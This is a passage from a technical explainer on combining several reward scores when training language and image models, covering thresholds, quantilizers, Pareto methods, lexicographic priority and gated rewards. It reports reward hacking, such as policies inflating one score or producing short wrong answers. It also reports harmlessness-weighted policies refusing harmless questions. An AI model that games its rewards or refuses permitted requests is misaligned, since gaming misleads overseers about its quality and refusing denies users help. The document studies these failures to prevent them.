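| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 7% |

If five scores are independent, requiring candidates to be above the median on every score passes about 3% of them. To keep half, each threshold must exclude only the lowest 13%. Real scores are rarely independent, though. Median thresholds would pass half the candidates if all five scores ranked them identically, and almost none if two scores ranked them in opposite orders.

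Empty sets are a problem in training. Suppose a response earns 1 if it exceeds all five median thresholds and 0 otherwise. At the start, when the policy still matches the reference, 78% of groups of eight would contain no passing response. Every response in such a group gets the same reward, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. With groups of 64, the figure falls to 13%.

Pass/fail bars also make the reward drop sharply just below the bar. If the bar for brevity is 0.70, A passes, but with a score of 0.69 it would fail and earn no more than a response with a brevity of 0. Training then doesn't reward improvements that leave a response below the bar. One remedy is to reward a response for each bar it clears, but this turns the rule back into a sum, so clearing the brevity bar can make up for missing the safety bar.

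### Why stop short of the highest score?

The main argument for thresholds is that extreme scores are often the least reliable. *Another view of quantilizers* considers a score that is accurate on average over some base distribution, such as the reference policy's responses. Such a score can still be very wrong on rare responses. If the reference policy writes a response once in a million times, overrating it by 1,000 points adds only 0.001 to the average error. Choosing the highest-scoring response could then select the overrated one.

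A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring share *q* of the base distribution instead of always picking the highest-scoring response. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced this proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher there. No response becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution, a limit that always picking the highest score lacks. With *q* = 0.1, a disaster that happens once in 10,000 responses under the base distribution can happen at most once in 1,000 under the quantilizer.

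The guarantee requires a reasonably good base distribution. According to the University of Cambridge's *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019), a summary of a paper by Ryan Carey, quantilizing has better guarantees than its alternatives when the score overestimates performance, but either plain imitation or full optimisation does better when the score underestimates it.

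QRPO's ideal policy has nearly the same limit, since its formula makes no response more than about 1/β times as likely, or 10 times for β = 0.1. However, Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat results with β = 0.0003, which allows a factor of more than 3,000. They also saw sharp declines later in training when β was small. Updating the reference between rounds multiplies the limits, so after two rounds with β = 0.1, the best responses can be 100 times as likely as at the start.

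Adding thresholds also weakens the protection. If 3.1% of reference responses clear all five median thresholds, choosing among them can make a response 32 times as likely as it was before selection. That is as much selection pressure as taking the top 3.1% on one score, even though each threshold is only the median.

### A smoother threshold

Wang and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on combining rewards, replace the cliff with a curve. They call a response good on a quality if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Its transformed reward is the logarithm of the probability of that preference:

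*u* = log σ(*r* − *r*_ref)

where *r*_ref is the reward of the reference response to the same prompt. They often set it at a percentile of the starting model's rewards.

Well below the reference, the curve is almost a straight line, so each one-point improvement raises the transformed score by about the same amount. Above the reference, the curve flattens, so further improvement adds little. A response level with the reference gets log 0.5 = −0.69, one 3 points below gets −3.05, and none can get more than 0. Suppose one response is 3 points below the reference on helpfulness and 10 above on harmlessness, and another is level on both. Adding the differences from the reference ranks the first response higher, 7 to 0, but adding the transformed scores ranks the second higher, −1.39 to −3.05.

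If judgements of one quality are independent of judgements of the other for a given response, the probabilities multiply, so the sum of their logarithms is the log-probability that the response is good on both counts. In Wang and colleagues' earlier example, the response with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 has a 0.81 probability of being good on both counts. The response with 0.45 and 0.99 has a probability of about 0.45, although both responses had the same raw sum.

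The flattening also limits the reward for extremes. Suppose the drift penalty has a weight of 1 and a response's chance of beating the reference rises from 99% to 99.9%. Relative to its starting probability, the response becomes about 10 times as likely under raw rewards, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed reward.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless, using one reward model for each quality. Their baseline was a weighted sum with the best of nine weights between 0.1 and 0.9. A response won if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The sum of transformed rewards won more often than the baseline, both in training and when choosing the best of up to 191 samples. Its advantage was largest when the policy had drifted far from the starting model, because the baseline's win rate fell there. When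 they trained on one quality at a time, the transformation also reduced how often the model wrote lists or told people to consult a professional, habits that the reward models scored highly.

A win required both qualities to exceed the median. The transformed sum rewards nearly the same thing, so the test favours it over a weighted sum. The larger reward model also learned from the same preference data as the smaller ones and may share their errors. In the helpfulness experiments, the transformation also helped according to a separate AI judge. Neither subtracting the reference nor applying the curve improved results by itself.

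### Stopping where a score stops tracking quality

A threshold can also mark the point beyond which a score is no longer evidence of quality. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2023) calls this the proxy point. Constrained reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) keeps scores near chosen values instead of maximizing them.

"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" describes experiments with GPT-2 trained to continue everyday conversations. One score measured overlap with a human's reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other text metrics stood in for true quality, to save the cost of human ratings. When either score was maximised alone, without a penalty for drifting from the original model, quality first rose and then fell. A surface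 fitted to quality as a function of both scores peaked at different values from those found by maximising each score alone. So if the scores are related, a developer can't find each threshold separately.

To enforce the thresholds, the method solves

max over π, min over μ ≥ 0: *v*₀(π) + Σᵢ μᵢ(*v*ᵢ(π) − θᵢ)

where *v*ᵢ is the policy's average on score *i*, θᵢ is its threshold, and *v*₀ rewards staying close to the original model. The algorithm raises the weight μᵢ while a score is below its threshold and lowers it towards zero once the score is above. Changing a score's units doesn't change which policies meet the thresholds, provided the threshold changes too.

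Training on one score can still raise another past its proxy point. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore also try a version that requires each average to equal its threshold, which lets the algorithm push a score back down. They report that constrained training improves evaluation performance. They also describe a procedure that uses less compute by searching for the proxy points during a single run. Both approaches need a trusted measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a learned reward model and uses the most conservative proxy point from several runs.

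Other constrained methods use thresholds as minimums. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the common set-up, in which training maximises one main score and keeps the others above set levels. These minimums don't stop training from pushing the main score past its proxy point.

Constraints on averages also allow individual responses to score far below the threshold. The five invented responses have an average safety of exactly 0.70, so a policy that produced each of them equally often would meet a safety threshold of 0.70, even though D scores 0.30.

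### Choosing the bar

Setting each threshold is a value judgement, much like choosing a weight. Wang and colleagues treat their reference levels this way, since raising the level for helpfulness makes training concentrate more on helpfulness. They set both reference levels at the median for choosing among samples, where equal weights had worked best in the baseline. For training, where a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness had worked best, they raised the helpfulness level to the 75th percentile.

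A percentile also doesn't measure whether the reference is acceptable. If the reference policy answers a dangerous request unsafely nine times out of ten, its median response is unsafe but still meets a median threshold. When training for harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference, which made the threshold's meaning independent of the starting model's behavior.

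A threshold based on the current group also depends on the other candidates. Adding two copies of F, the completely wrong response with average safety and brevity, to the five invented candidates makes B's correctness of 60 the median, so B passes alongside A without having improved. A threshold taken from a fixed reference policy would not change, so a developer could not lower it by submitting poor candidates.

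## What can Pareto comparison decide, and what does it leave open?

Pareto comparison needs no weights or thresholds. It ranks one candidate above another only if the first dominates the second, meaning the first is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates.

### Three decisions out of ten

Among the five invented candidates, A is more correct, safer and briefer than C and D, so it dominates them. B dominates E in the same way. The other seven pairs remain undecided. A and B form the Pareto front, and neither dominates the other, because A leads by 30 points on correctness while B leads by 0.08 on safety and 0.25 on brevity.

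No change of units, choice of positive weights or additional candidate can reverse the three decisions that Pareto comparison makes, and the Borda count always agrees with them. Counting a score twice doesn't affect them either, although it does affect results under standardised weights.

However, a tiny lead on one score can prevent a decision. If E's safety were 0.901 instead of 0.88, B would no longer dominate it, even though B is still more correct and briefer. Measurement error can therefore put a candidate on the Pareto front.

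### The front grows with every added score

Suppose eight candidates have two independent scores without ties. Sort them from best to worst on the first score. The candidate in place *k* avoids being dominated only if it has the best second score among the top *k*, which has a probability of 1/*k*. The average size of the front is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8 = 2.7. With three scores, the candidate in place *k* must be undominated among the top *k* on the other two scores. That has a probability of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*)/*k*, and the average front has 4.5 candidates. The same reasoning gives the remaining figures:

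| Independent scores | Pairs that dominance decides | Average front, 8 candidates | Average front, 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 25% | 4.5 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 5.8 | 22.1 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 6.7 | 32.8 |

With five scores, Pareto comparison eliminates only about one of eight candidates on average. Adding candidates enlarges the Pareto front more slowly than adding scores does. *Pareto Optimal Solutions for Smoothed Analysts* (2010) cites a lower bound for *N* candidates with *K* independent, evenly spread scores, where the front grows at least in proportion to (log *N*)^(*K*−1).

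Scores that conflict leave even more pairs undecided. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) measured how often two reward models put a pair of responses in the same order. For two scores without ties, this is the share of pairs that dominance can decide. The share would be 50% if the scores were independent, but it was 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness, 36–38% for humour and helpfulness, and 44% for the quality and faithfulness of summaries.

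### Every point on the front has its weights

A policy can choose between responses at random, which makes it possible to mix two policies. If a policy writes A half the time and B half the time, its average scores lie halfway between theirs. If every such mixture is allowed, the average scores that policies can reach form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two reachable points is also reachable. This connects the front to weighted sums:

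1. Take a Pareto-optimal policy, which no other policy dominates. Its average scores must lie on the outer edge of the set.
2. Because the set is convex, a straight line can touch the edge at that point with the whole set on one side. With three scores, a plane does the same.
3. The slope of the line or plane gives each score a weight of zero or more. No reachable policy has a higher sum under those weights.

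Conversely, if all the weights are positive, a policy with the highest weighted sum must be Pareto-optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum.

The weights may not single out one policy, though. If A and B are compared only on correctness (as a fraction) and brevity, A has the higher weighted sum when correctness gets more than about 45% of the weight, and B does when it gets less. At the weights where A and B tie, every mixture of the two ties with them, so no choice of weights makes one mixture score higher than all the others.

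Without mixing, a weighted sum can miss parts of the front altogether. Add a candidate G with a correctness of 0.72 and a brevity of 0.80:

| Candidate | Correctness | Brevity | Larger shortfall from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| G | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

Neither A nor B dominates G, but no weighted sum chooses G, because A beats it if correctness gets more than 36% of the weight and B beats it if correctness gets less than 56%. An even mixture of A and B would also beat G on both averages, at 0.75 and 0.825. But a user who asks one question gets a single response rather than an average, and might well prefer G. Lee and colleagues say that assuming policies can be mixed is an idealisation for any single model.

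A different rule, weighted Chebyshev, can choose G. It multiplies each score's shortfall from a target by a weight and picks the candidate whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights and a target of 1, it picks G. If the weight on correctness is three times as large, it picks A. *A Tale of Two Problems* (Zhang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) explains that varying the weights in this rule can reach the whole weak Pareto front, which also includes candidates that a rival beats on some scores and ties on others.

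Pareto methods therefore postpone the choice of weights. Anyone who picks A from the front accepts that 30 points of correctness make up for 0.08 of safety and 0.25 of brevity. The Nash product can make the choice automatically, but its exponents are weights too. Postponing the choice helps in practice because comparing two actual candidates is easier than setting an exchange rate for all possible ones. In training, however, the policy has to move in some direction at every step, so either the algorithm sets the trade-off or the developer trains a policy that can make several different trade-offs.

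### Steps that improve every reward

The gradient of a reward is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that reward fastest. An older method, the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA), combines the gradients *g*ᵢ of several rewards by solving

min over *c*: ‖Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*g*ᵢ‖², with every *c*ᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ *c*ᵢ = 1

The solution is the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. A small step along it improves every reward unless the vector is zero. In that case, the policy is Pareto stationary, which means that no small step improves all the rewards at once.

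MGDA still calculates weights, and the resulting direction depends on the units of the rewards. If two rewards have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1), MGDA gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and the combined direction (0.3, 0.9) raises both rewards equally fast. Dividing the first reward by 3 makes its gradient (1, 0), so the weights become equal and the direction changes to (0.5, 0.5).

Comparing gradients is expensive when a model has billions of parameters. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, propose a cheaper method called PAMA, which replaces the gradients with advantages:

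min over *c*: (Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*A*ᵢ)², with every *c*ᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ *c*ᵢ = 1

A weighted average can take any value between the smallest and largest advantage, so the solution is whichever of those values is closest to zero:

- If all the advantages are positive, it is the smallest one.
- If some are positive and others negative, it is zero.
- If all are negative, it is the one closest to zero.

PAMA sets negative advantages to zero beforehand, so the third case also gives zero. Training then makes a response more likely only if it did better than expected on every reward, and the smallest advantage determines the strength of the update.

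If we use the standardised scores of the five invented responses as advantages, A gets +0.15, its advantage on brevity, and the other four get zero. B is on the Pareto front but gets zero because its correctness is below average. C and D aren't penalised, although A dominates them. In effect, PAMA scores each response by its worst advantage, which is a stricter test than being undominated.

He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point. This is weaker than reaching the Pareto front, since larger changes to the policy might still improve every reward. Zhang and colleagues note that finding even weakly Pareto-optimal solutions is NP-hard in general for non-convex problems, meaning no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. PAMA's convergence guarantee also doesn't determine which trade-off the policy reaches.

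The experiments compared PAMA with a fixed weighted sum and with MGDA-UB, a version of MGDA that needs less computation. GPT-2 learned to write long, positive film reviews, and LLaMA-2 7B learned to give long, harmless answers.

| Model and reward | MGDA-UB | Fixed weighted sum | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, positive sentiment | 1.47 | 1.62 | 2.32 |
| GPT-2, length | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, harmlessness | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
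| LLaMA-2 7B, length | 9.08 | 5.35 | 3.14 |

PAMA dominates both alternatives on GPT-2. On LLaMA-2, its answers were the most harmless but also the shortest, so no method dominates another. He and Maghsudi call this a favourable trade-off, but that judgement requires weighing harmlessness against length. The LLaMA-2 result also comes from a single run, and a weighted sum with more weight on harmlessness might have come closer to PAMA.

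### Choosing the weights when using the model

A developer can also train one policy to follow whatever weights a user gives it. Lee and colleagues put the weights at the start of the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, the policy's reward is the sum of the individual reward scores, multiplied by those weights. The developer still has to decide which weights to use in training.

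Their experiments with fixed distributions of weights found no choice that always worked. Training mostly on balanced weights was the best of three options for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore changes the distribution during training:

max over the policy, min over α: average of Σₖ *w*ₖ*J*ₖ, with the weights *w* drawn from a distribution set by α

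Here *J*ₖ is the policy's average reward on score *k* when the prompt contains the weights *w*. Each round has three steps:

1. The policy answers eight prompts with weights drawn from the current distribution.
2. The algorithm ranks the responses on each score, smooths the ranks, and adds them up using the weights in each prompt. It then shifts the distribution towards weights that produced low totals.
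3. The policy trains on 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution.

Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B and tested each method with 11 sets of weights per pair of scores. They measured a front by its hypervolume, which for two scores is the area between the front and a fixed poor reference point. If the front has only one candidate, this area equals the Nash product of its gains over the reference point. They also recorded each method's lowest weighted reward across the sets of weights.

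| Method | Training cost (GPU hours) | Harmless–helpful: area | Harmless–helpful: worst reward | Summaries: area | Summaries: worst reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.29 | 0.92 | −0.27 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 0.41 | 1.47 | −0.18 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.60 | 0.02 | 1.32 | −0.24 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 | 0.32 | 0.79 | −0.62 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 0.76 | 1.48 | −0.28 |

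The two "soup" methods train a separate model for each score and average their parameters. Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt, and Panacea builds the weights into small added layers. Training a separate model for each of the 11 sets of weights took 102 GPU hours.

MAESTRO was clearly ahead on harmlessness and helpfulness. On summaries, it led Bone Soups in area by much less than the variation between runs, and three other methods had a better worst reward. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the lack of conflict between the two summary scores. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses regardless of the weights.

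Users may also misread the weights. The policy trains on the sum of the raw rewards, so "50% harmless, 50% helpful" doesn't make the two qualities equally important. Because the reward is still a weighted sum, there is also no reason to expect the method to produce responses like G.

### Moving images towards a front

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, use fronts as training targets for an image generator. They argue that prompts differ in how high a good image can score. Pushing every image towards the same total then encourages reward hacking on prompts where no good image can reach it. Their method, PG-OT, gives each prompt its own target:

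1. Before training, the generator makes 50 images per prompt. Four reward models score them, and the undominated images form the prompt's front.
2. During training, the algorithm finds the cheapest way to move the scores of dominated images onto the front. This is an optimal transport problem, in which the cost of a move is the squared distance between two sets of scores. Training changes the generator to reduce the total cost.
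3. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o checks sample images for signs of reward hacking, such as excessive colour saturation. If it finds any, it removes the reward model responsible, and training resumes from an earlier checkpoint.
4. Once the remaining reward models look reliable, each image's target becomes the set of newly generated images that dominate it.

The squared distance still weights reward models by how much their scores vary. On one prompt, the standard deviation was 0.09 for a reward model called ICT and 0.0006 for another called HP, so without rescaling, a typical difference on ICT adds about 20,000 times as much to the squared distance as a typical difference on HP.

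In the main run, GPT-4o removed one reward model, HPS, at step 200 and another, CLIP, at step 600, leaving ICT and HP. Ba and colleagues then compared images from each trained generator with images from the original Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo:

| Training method | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four scores | Worse on all four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Sum of four scores, equal weights | 26.6% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
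| Sum of four scores, best weights tried | 28.3% to 29.5% | 12.4% to 13.4% | 2.6% to 3.7% |
| PG-OT, fixed fronts, no GPT-4o check | 34.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| PG-OT, fixed fronts, with the check | 38.5% | 14.9% | 4.3% |
| Full PG-OT | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

(The third row covers two sets of weights, because the best set depends on the column.)

Full PG-OT did best in every column, although the first column favours it because ICT and HP were the two scores it finished training on. On all four scores, one image dominated the other in only 19.5% of comparisons between full PG-OT and the original model. The other 80.5% were mixed. Only 43.6% of full PG-OT's images beat the original on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches the prompt.

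Human judgements give stronger support. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred PG-OT to the original model 76% of the time, to one of the weighted sums 80% of the time, and to training on HP alone 61% of the time.

Much of the protection against reward hacking comes from the GPT-4o check. Adding it to the fixed fronts doubled the share of images that improved on all four scores and cut the share that got worse on all four from 7.2% to 4.3%. Without the check, the fixed fronts did worse than a plain weighted sum on both measures. Good results on images may not carry over to text, since Li and colleagues found that correctness collapsed across the aggregation rules they tested on language models.

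### One inflated score secures a place

A candidate with the single highest value on any score can't be dominated, because no rival is at least as good on that score. A dominates F, the completely wrong response with average safety and brevity. But if F is cut to a few words and its brevity rises to 0.96, just above B's 0.95, it joins A and B on the front, even though its correctness is still 0. A developer who then picks from the front at random will choose F a third of the time.

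The same thing can happen at one end of a front. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on HH-RLHF, a dataset of assistant conversations, policies set to put most weight on harmlessness refused to answer harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, but a different harmlessness model penalised them. When Lee and colleagues rescored the responses with reward models not used in training, the half of each front that favoured harmlessness became worse on both scores.

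An inflated score can keep a candidate like F on the front, but it can't make that candidate dominate better ones like A and B. Requiring a response to dominate a baseline is therefore much harder to exploit than requiring it to be undominated. PAMA's rule is similarly strict, since a very high advantage on brevity doesn't help if the advantage on correctness is negative. But a bad response can still pass both tests if every score contains an error in its favour.

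Developers can also set limits before computing the front to exclude candidates like F. They could require a correctness of at least 0.50, or cap brevity at 0.95 so that F ties with B on brevity and B dominates it. Ba and colleagues build such a limit into their definition of the front, which covers only images that people would find acceptable. Their algorithm can't apply that definition directly because it computes the front from reward scores alone, and those scores don't show which images people would accept.

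## When should one score take strict priority over another?

Pareto comparison doesn't decide between A and B, but a priority order does. A lexicographic order ranks candidates by the most important score and uses the next score only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. This works well if the first score represents a hard requirement, such as a correct answer. If the first score is finely graded, the designer has to specify which differences are too small to matter.

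### Strict order, slack and thresholds

With safety first, the five invented candidates rank B, E, A, C, D. With correctness first, they rank A, C, D, B, E. Only the first score affects each ranking, because no two candidates tie on safety or correctness. Reward models produce numbers with many decimals, so exact ties almost never happen and the later scores are nearly useless.

One remedy is to add slack, so that the rule keeps every candidate within a set distance of the best first score and then compares those candidates on the next score. With safety first and a slack of 0.10, the cutoff is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. A, B and E pass, and A wins because it has the highest correctness score of the three.

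A threshold, unlike a slack, treats all values above a fixed level as equal. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) illustrates the difference with a journey. A traveller with a slack wants to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest possible time, while one with a threshold wants to arrive within 30 minutes.

The two remedies can disagree once another candidate appears. Let H be a refusal to answer, with a correctness of 0 and a safety of 1.00:

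| Rule, with safety first and correctness second | Winner among A to E | Winner after adding H |
|---|---|---|
| Strict order | B | H |
| Slack of 0.10 | A | B |
| Threshold of 0.80 | A | A |

H raises the cutoff under slack to 0.90, which excludes A, but the threshold stays the same. If no candidate reaches the threshold, the rule compares them on safety, so it never excludes every candidate, as requiring a minimum on every score can.

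Slack also has to be measured from the best score on the higher-priority metric, because comparing candidates two at a time can produce a cycle. Suppose candidates A, B and C have safety scores of 0.90, 0.82 and 0.74 and correctness scores of 60, 70 and 80. With a slack of 0.10 on safety, B beats A and C beats B on correctness, but A beats C on safety because their safety scores differ by 0.16.

Another option is to divide the earlier score into bins. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) ranks correct responses above wrong ones, then groups the correct ones into length bins of a chosen width, shortest first, and ranks the responses within each bin by a reward model's score. If the bins are 500 tokens wide, the reward model's score determines the order of two correct responses of 510 and 990 tokens. A correct response of 1,010 tokens ranks below both, however high its reward score.

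A large weight can produce the same ranking as strict priority on a given set of candidates. Weighting safety at 6 and correctness (as a fraction) at 1 reproduces the order B, E, A, C, D. But smaller gaps in safety require larger weights, so no single weight works for every possible gap. If the first score is pass/fail, any gap is 1 and a moderate weight is enough.

### Training a policy with a priority order

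Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the order for policies. Let *J*ᵢ(π) be the average total reward of policy π on score *i*, where score 1 is the most important. Start with the set Π₀ of all policies and shrink it once for each score:

Πᵢ = all π in Πᵢ₋₁ for which (the highest *J*ᵢ in Πᵢ₋₁) − *J*ᵢ(π) ≤ εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the slack on score *i*. With every slack at zero, the policies left at the end are lexicographically optimal.

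This slack applies to averages, so a policy can use it by mixing responses. Suppose a policy can write only A to E, and the slack on safety is 0.04, so its average safety must be at least 0.86. It reaches this minimum by writing A and B half the time each, for an average correctness of 75. A developer choosing a single candidate with the same slack would have to take B, with a correctness of 60.

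Skalse and colleagues give two kinds of algorithm for an agent that takes a series of actions, such as a robot crossing a room. The first kind estimates *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), the total future reward on score *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. Apart from occasional random exploration, the agent repeats these steps:

1. Keep the actions whose *Q*₁ is within a tolerance τ of the highest.
2. Among those, keep the actions whose *Q*₂ is within τ of the highest that remains, and continue through the other scores.
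3. Pick one of the remaining actions at random.
4. Update each estimate using the reward *r*ᵢ received and the next state *s*′:

 *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α)*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) + α(*r*ᵢ + γ max *Q*ᵢ(*s*′, *a*′))

The learning rate α sets the size of the update, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The maximum covers only actions that are good enough on every score ranked above *i*.

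Skalse and colleagues prove that this converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under several conditions, including that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and that τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of two actions. This presumably means the smallest gap above zero, since the condition would otherwise rule out exact ties, the only cases where a later score matters. Nobody knows that gap in advance. For any other τ, they prove that the shortfall on each of the first two scores is eventually at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that bound is 1.

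The second kind of algorithm adjusts the policy directly. It improves score *i* while requiring each more important score to stay within τ of the level it has already reached. As in constrained RLHF, the algorithm raises a multiplier λ on any score that falls below its level. More important scores also get faster learning rates β, so all the scores can train at the same time. Each update then follows a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights

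*c*ᵢ = βᵢ + λᵢ(βᵢ₊₁ + … + βₘ)

where *m* is the number of scores. The algorithm thus enforces a strict order through weights, but it keeps changing them to protect the higher scores.

The experiments put safety first and performance second. In a grid with unsafe squares, a neural-network version of the *Q* algorithm was the safest method but earned no reward, much like candidate H. The policy-based versions were about as safe as two rival methods that use constraints, and earned more reward than either. In a task of driving through a busy junction, every method collided about as often as a driver acting at random, but the cars learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the algorithm improves the second score when the first is too hard to improve. If safety is a hard requirement, however, the cars did not meet it, because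 reaching the destination more often does not make up for the collisions.

### Why thresholds break step-by-step learning

Algorithms that learn *Q* usually rely on the Bellman equation, in which the best value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted best value of the state it leads to. An agent can therefore choose well from its current state without remembering how it got there.

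When one score takes priority only until it reaches a threshold, the best action can depend on how many points the agent has already earned, which the current state doesn't record. Suppose an agent needs 10 points on its first score before the second one matters. If it reaches a junction with 9 points, it needs only 1 more and can concentrate on the second score, but if it arrives with 2, it still needs 8.

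Tercan and Prabhu show that the trouble remains even when the first score gives a reward only at the end. In their maze, the agent must reach a goal and, as a second priority, avoid penalty tiles. The direct route takes two moves and crosses a penalty tile, and a detour of four moves avoids it. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and γ = 0.9:

- At the start, the direct route is worth 0.90 and the detour 0.9³ = 0.73. The slack must be at least 0.17 for the agent to consider the detour.
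- On the last square before the goal, entering the goal is worth 1, and wasting a move first is worth 0.90. The slack must be below 0.10, or the agent may waste moves forever.

No single slack meets both conditions unless γ is below 0.62, and developers normally set γ close to 1. A fixed threshold fails too. If it equals the full value of the goal and γ is below 1, only the final move reaches it, so the agent ignores the penalties until then. If γ is 1, every move reaches it, so the agent can meet the threshold without ever arriving at the goal.

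Their own algorithm avoids *Q* and adjusts the policy using its total reward over whole episodes. It follows the gradient of the first score that is below its threshold. If that gradient conflicts with the gradient of a more important score, the algorithm rotates it until the angle between the two is at most 90° − Δ. The margin Δ is needed because a step at exactly 90° can still lower the more important score when the step is not tiny.

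When reaching the goal was the first priority, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded 90% of the time. When avoiding penalties came first and speed second, 7 of 10 did. The algorithm can therefore solve problems that the *Q* methods can't, but not reliably. GRPO scores complete responses and learns no *Q*, so it avoids the *Q* methods' failure.

### Gates in language-model training

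Language-model developers usually express priority with a gate, which withholds credit for an easy score until a harder one is satisfied. Liu and colleagues call the result a conditioned reward. Reward *k* keeps its value if reward *l* reaches a threshold *t*, and otherwise becomes 0. In one set of maths experiments, a response earned the length reward only if it was both correct and at most 4,000 tokens long:

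| Response | Total without the gate | Total with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

If correctness and length are both pass/fail rewards, and the length reward counts only when the response is correct, the total ranks responses lexicographically, with length mattering only among correct responses. This removes the easy reward for short, wrong answers.

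The gate helped GDPO, which standardises each reward before adding, more than it helped GRPO. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B, without and with the gate:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before training | GRPO accuracy | GDPO accuracy | GDPO, too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 55.4% | 50.2% → 53.3% | 53.1% → 57.7% | 0.2% → 12.3% |
| AMC | 82.9% | 83.8% → 82.9% | 84.0% → 85.9% | 0.3% → 3.8% |
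| Olympiad | 58.2% | 60.2% → 59.1% | 59.7% → 60.8% | 0.4% → 6.2% |
| Minerva | 49.8% | 53.2% → 53.2% | 53.8% → 53.4% | 0.1% → 1.0% |
| MATH | 93.6% | 94.1% → 93.2% | 93.9% → 93.9% | 0.1% → 1.4% |

Training for short answers had previously lowered accuracy on AIME, but GDPO with the gate raised it above the untrained model's. More responses exceeded the length limit on every benchmark, as expected when length has lower priority. Under GRPO, the gate lowered accuracy on three benchmarks and raised it on one.

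Changing the weights set the priority less reliably. Without the gate, lowering the length weight had little effect until the weight reached 0.25. (Lowering it is equivalent to raising the weight on correctness, because both algorithms rescale the total.) When Liu and colleagues added the gate, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of over-long responses, so the weight could be used for fine adjustments.

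In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) trained a model of about 30 billion parameters for correctness, reasoning quality and conciseness, and measured its accuracy on three sets of competition problems. With GDPO, correctness weights of 1, 5 and 25 gave accuracies of 55.9%, 60.7% and 70.0%, all below the starting model's 71.1%. A run with equal weights that set the other two rewards to zero on wrong answers reached 73.4%. That run may also have standardised the rewards differently from GDPO, so setting them to zero may not explain the whole gap.

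### When every response passes the gate

A gate affects only the responses that fail it. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) point out in *CONCUR* that GDPO can still give the secondary score too much influence among those that pass. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct and one has a length score 0.01 below the others. Correctness then contributes nothing because it doesn't vary, and standardising turns the small difference in length score into −2.47 for that response. This is a larger penalty than a wrong response gets in a group with four short, correct responses and four wrong ones, where each wrong response gets −1.87.

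If the main score is graded rather than pass/fail, a gated secondary score can also reverse the main score's ranking. Suppose programs earn a bonus for being short once they pass half their tests. A short program that passes 60% can then outrank a long one that passes 90%.

CONCUR changes the standardised secondary scores as little as possible so that a response with a higher main score never gets a lower secondary score, and all responses with the maximum main score get the same secondary score. Take three programs that pass 20%, 70% and 90% of their tests, with standardised length scores of −0.63, +1.15 and −0.52. The 90% program has a lower length score than the 70% program, so CONCUR replaces both scores with their average, +0.32. The 90% program then has a higher total score than the 70% program.

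When the main score is pass/fail, this removes all differences in length score among correct responses, so developers who want correct answers to become shorter lose much of the signal for that. An adaptive version keeps those differences if the secondary score has tended to agree with a graded main score during training.

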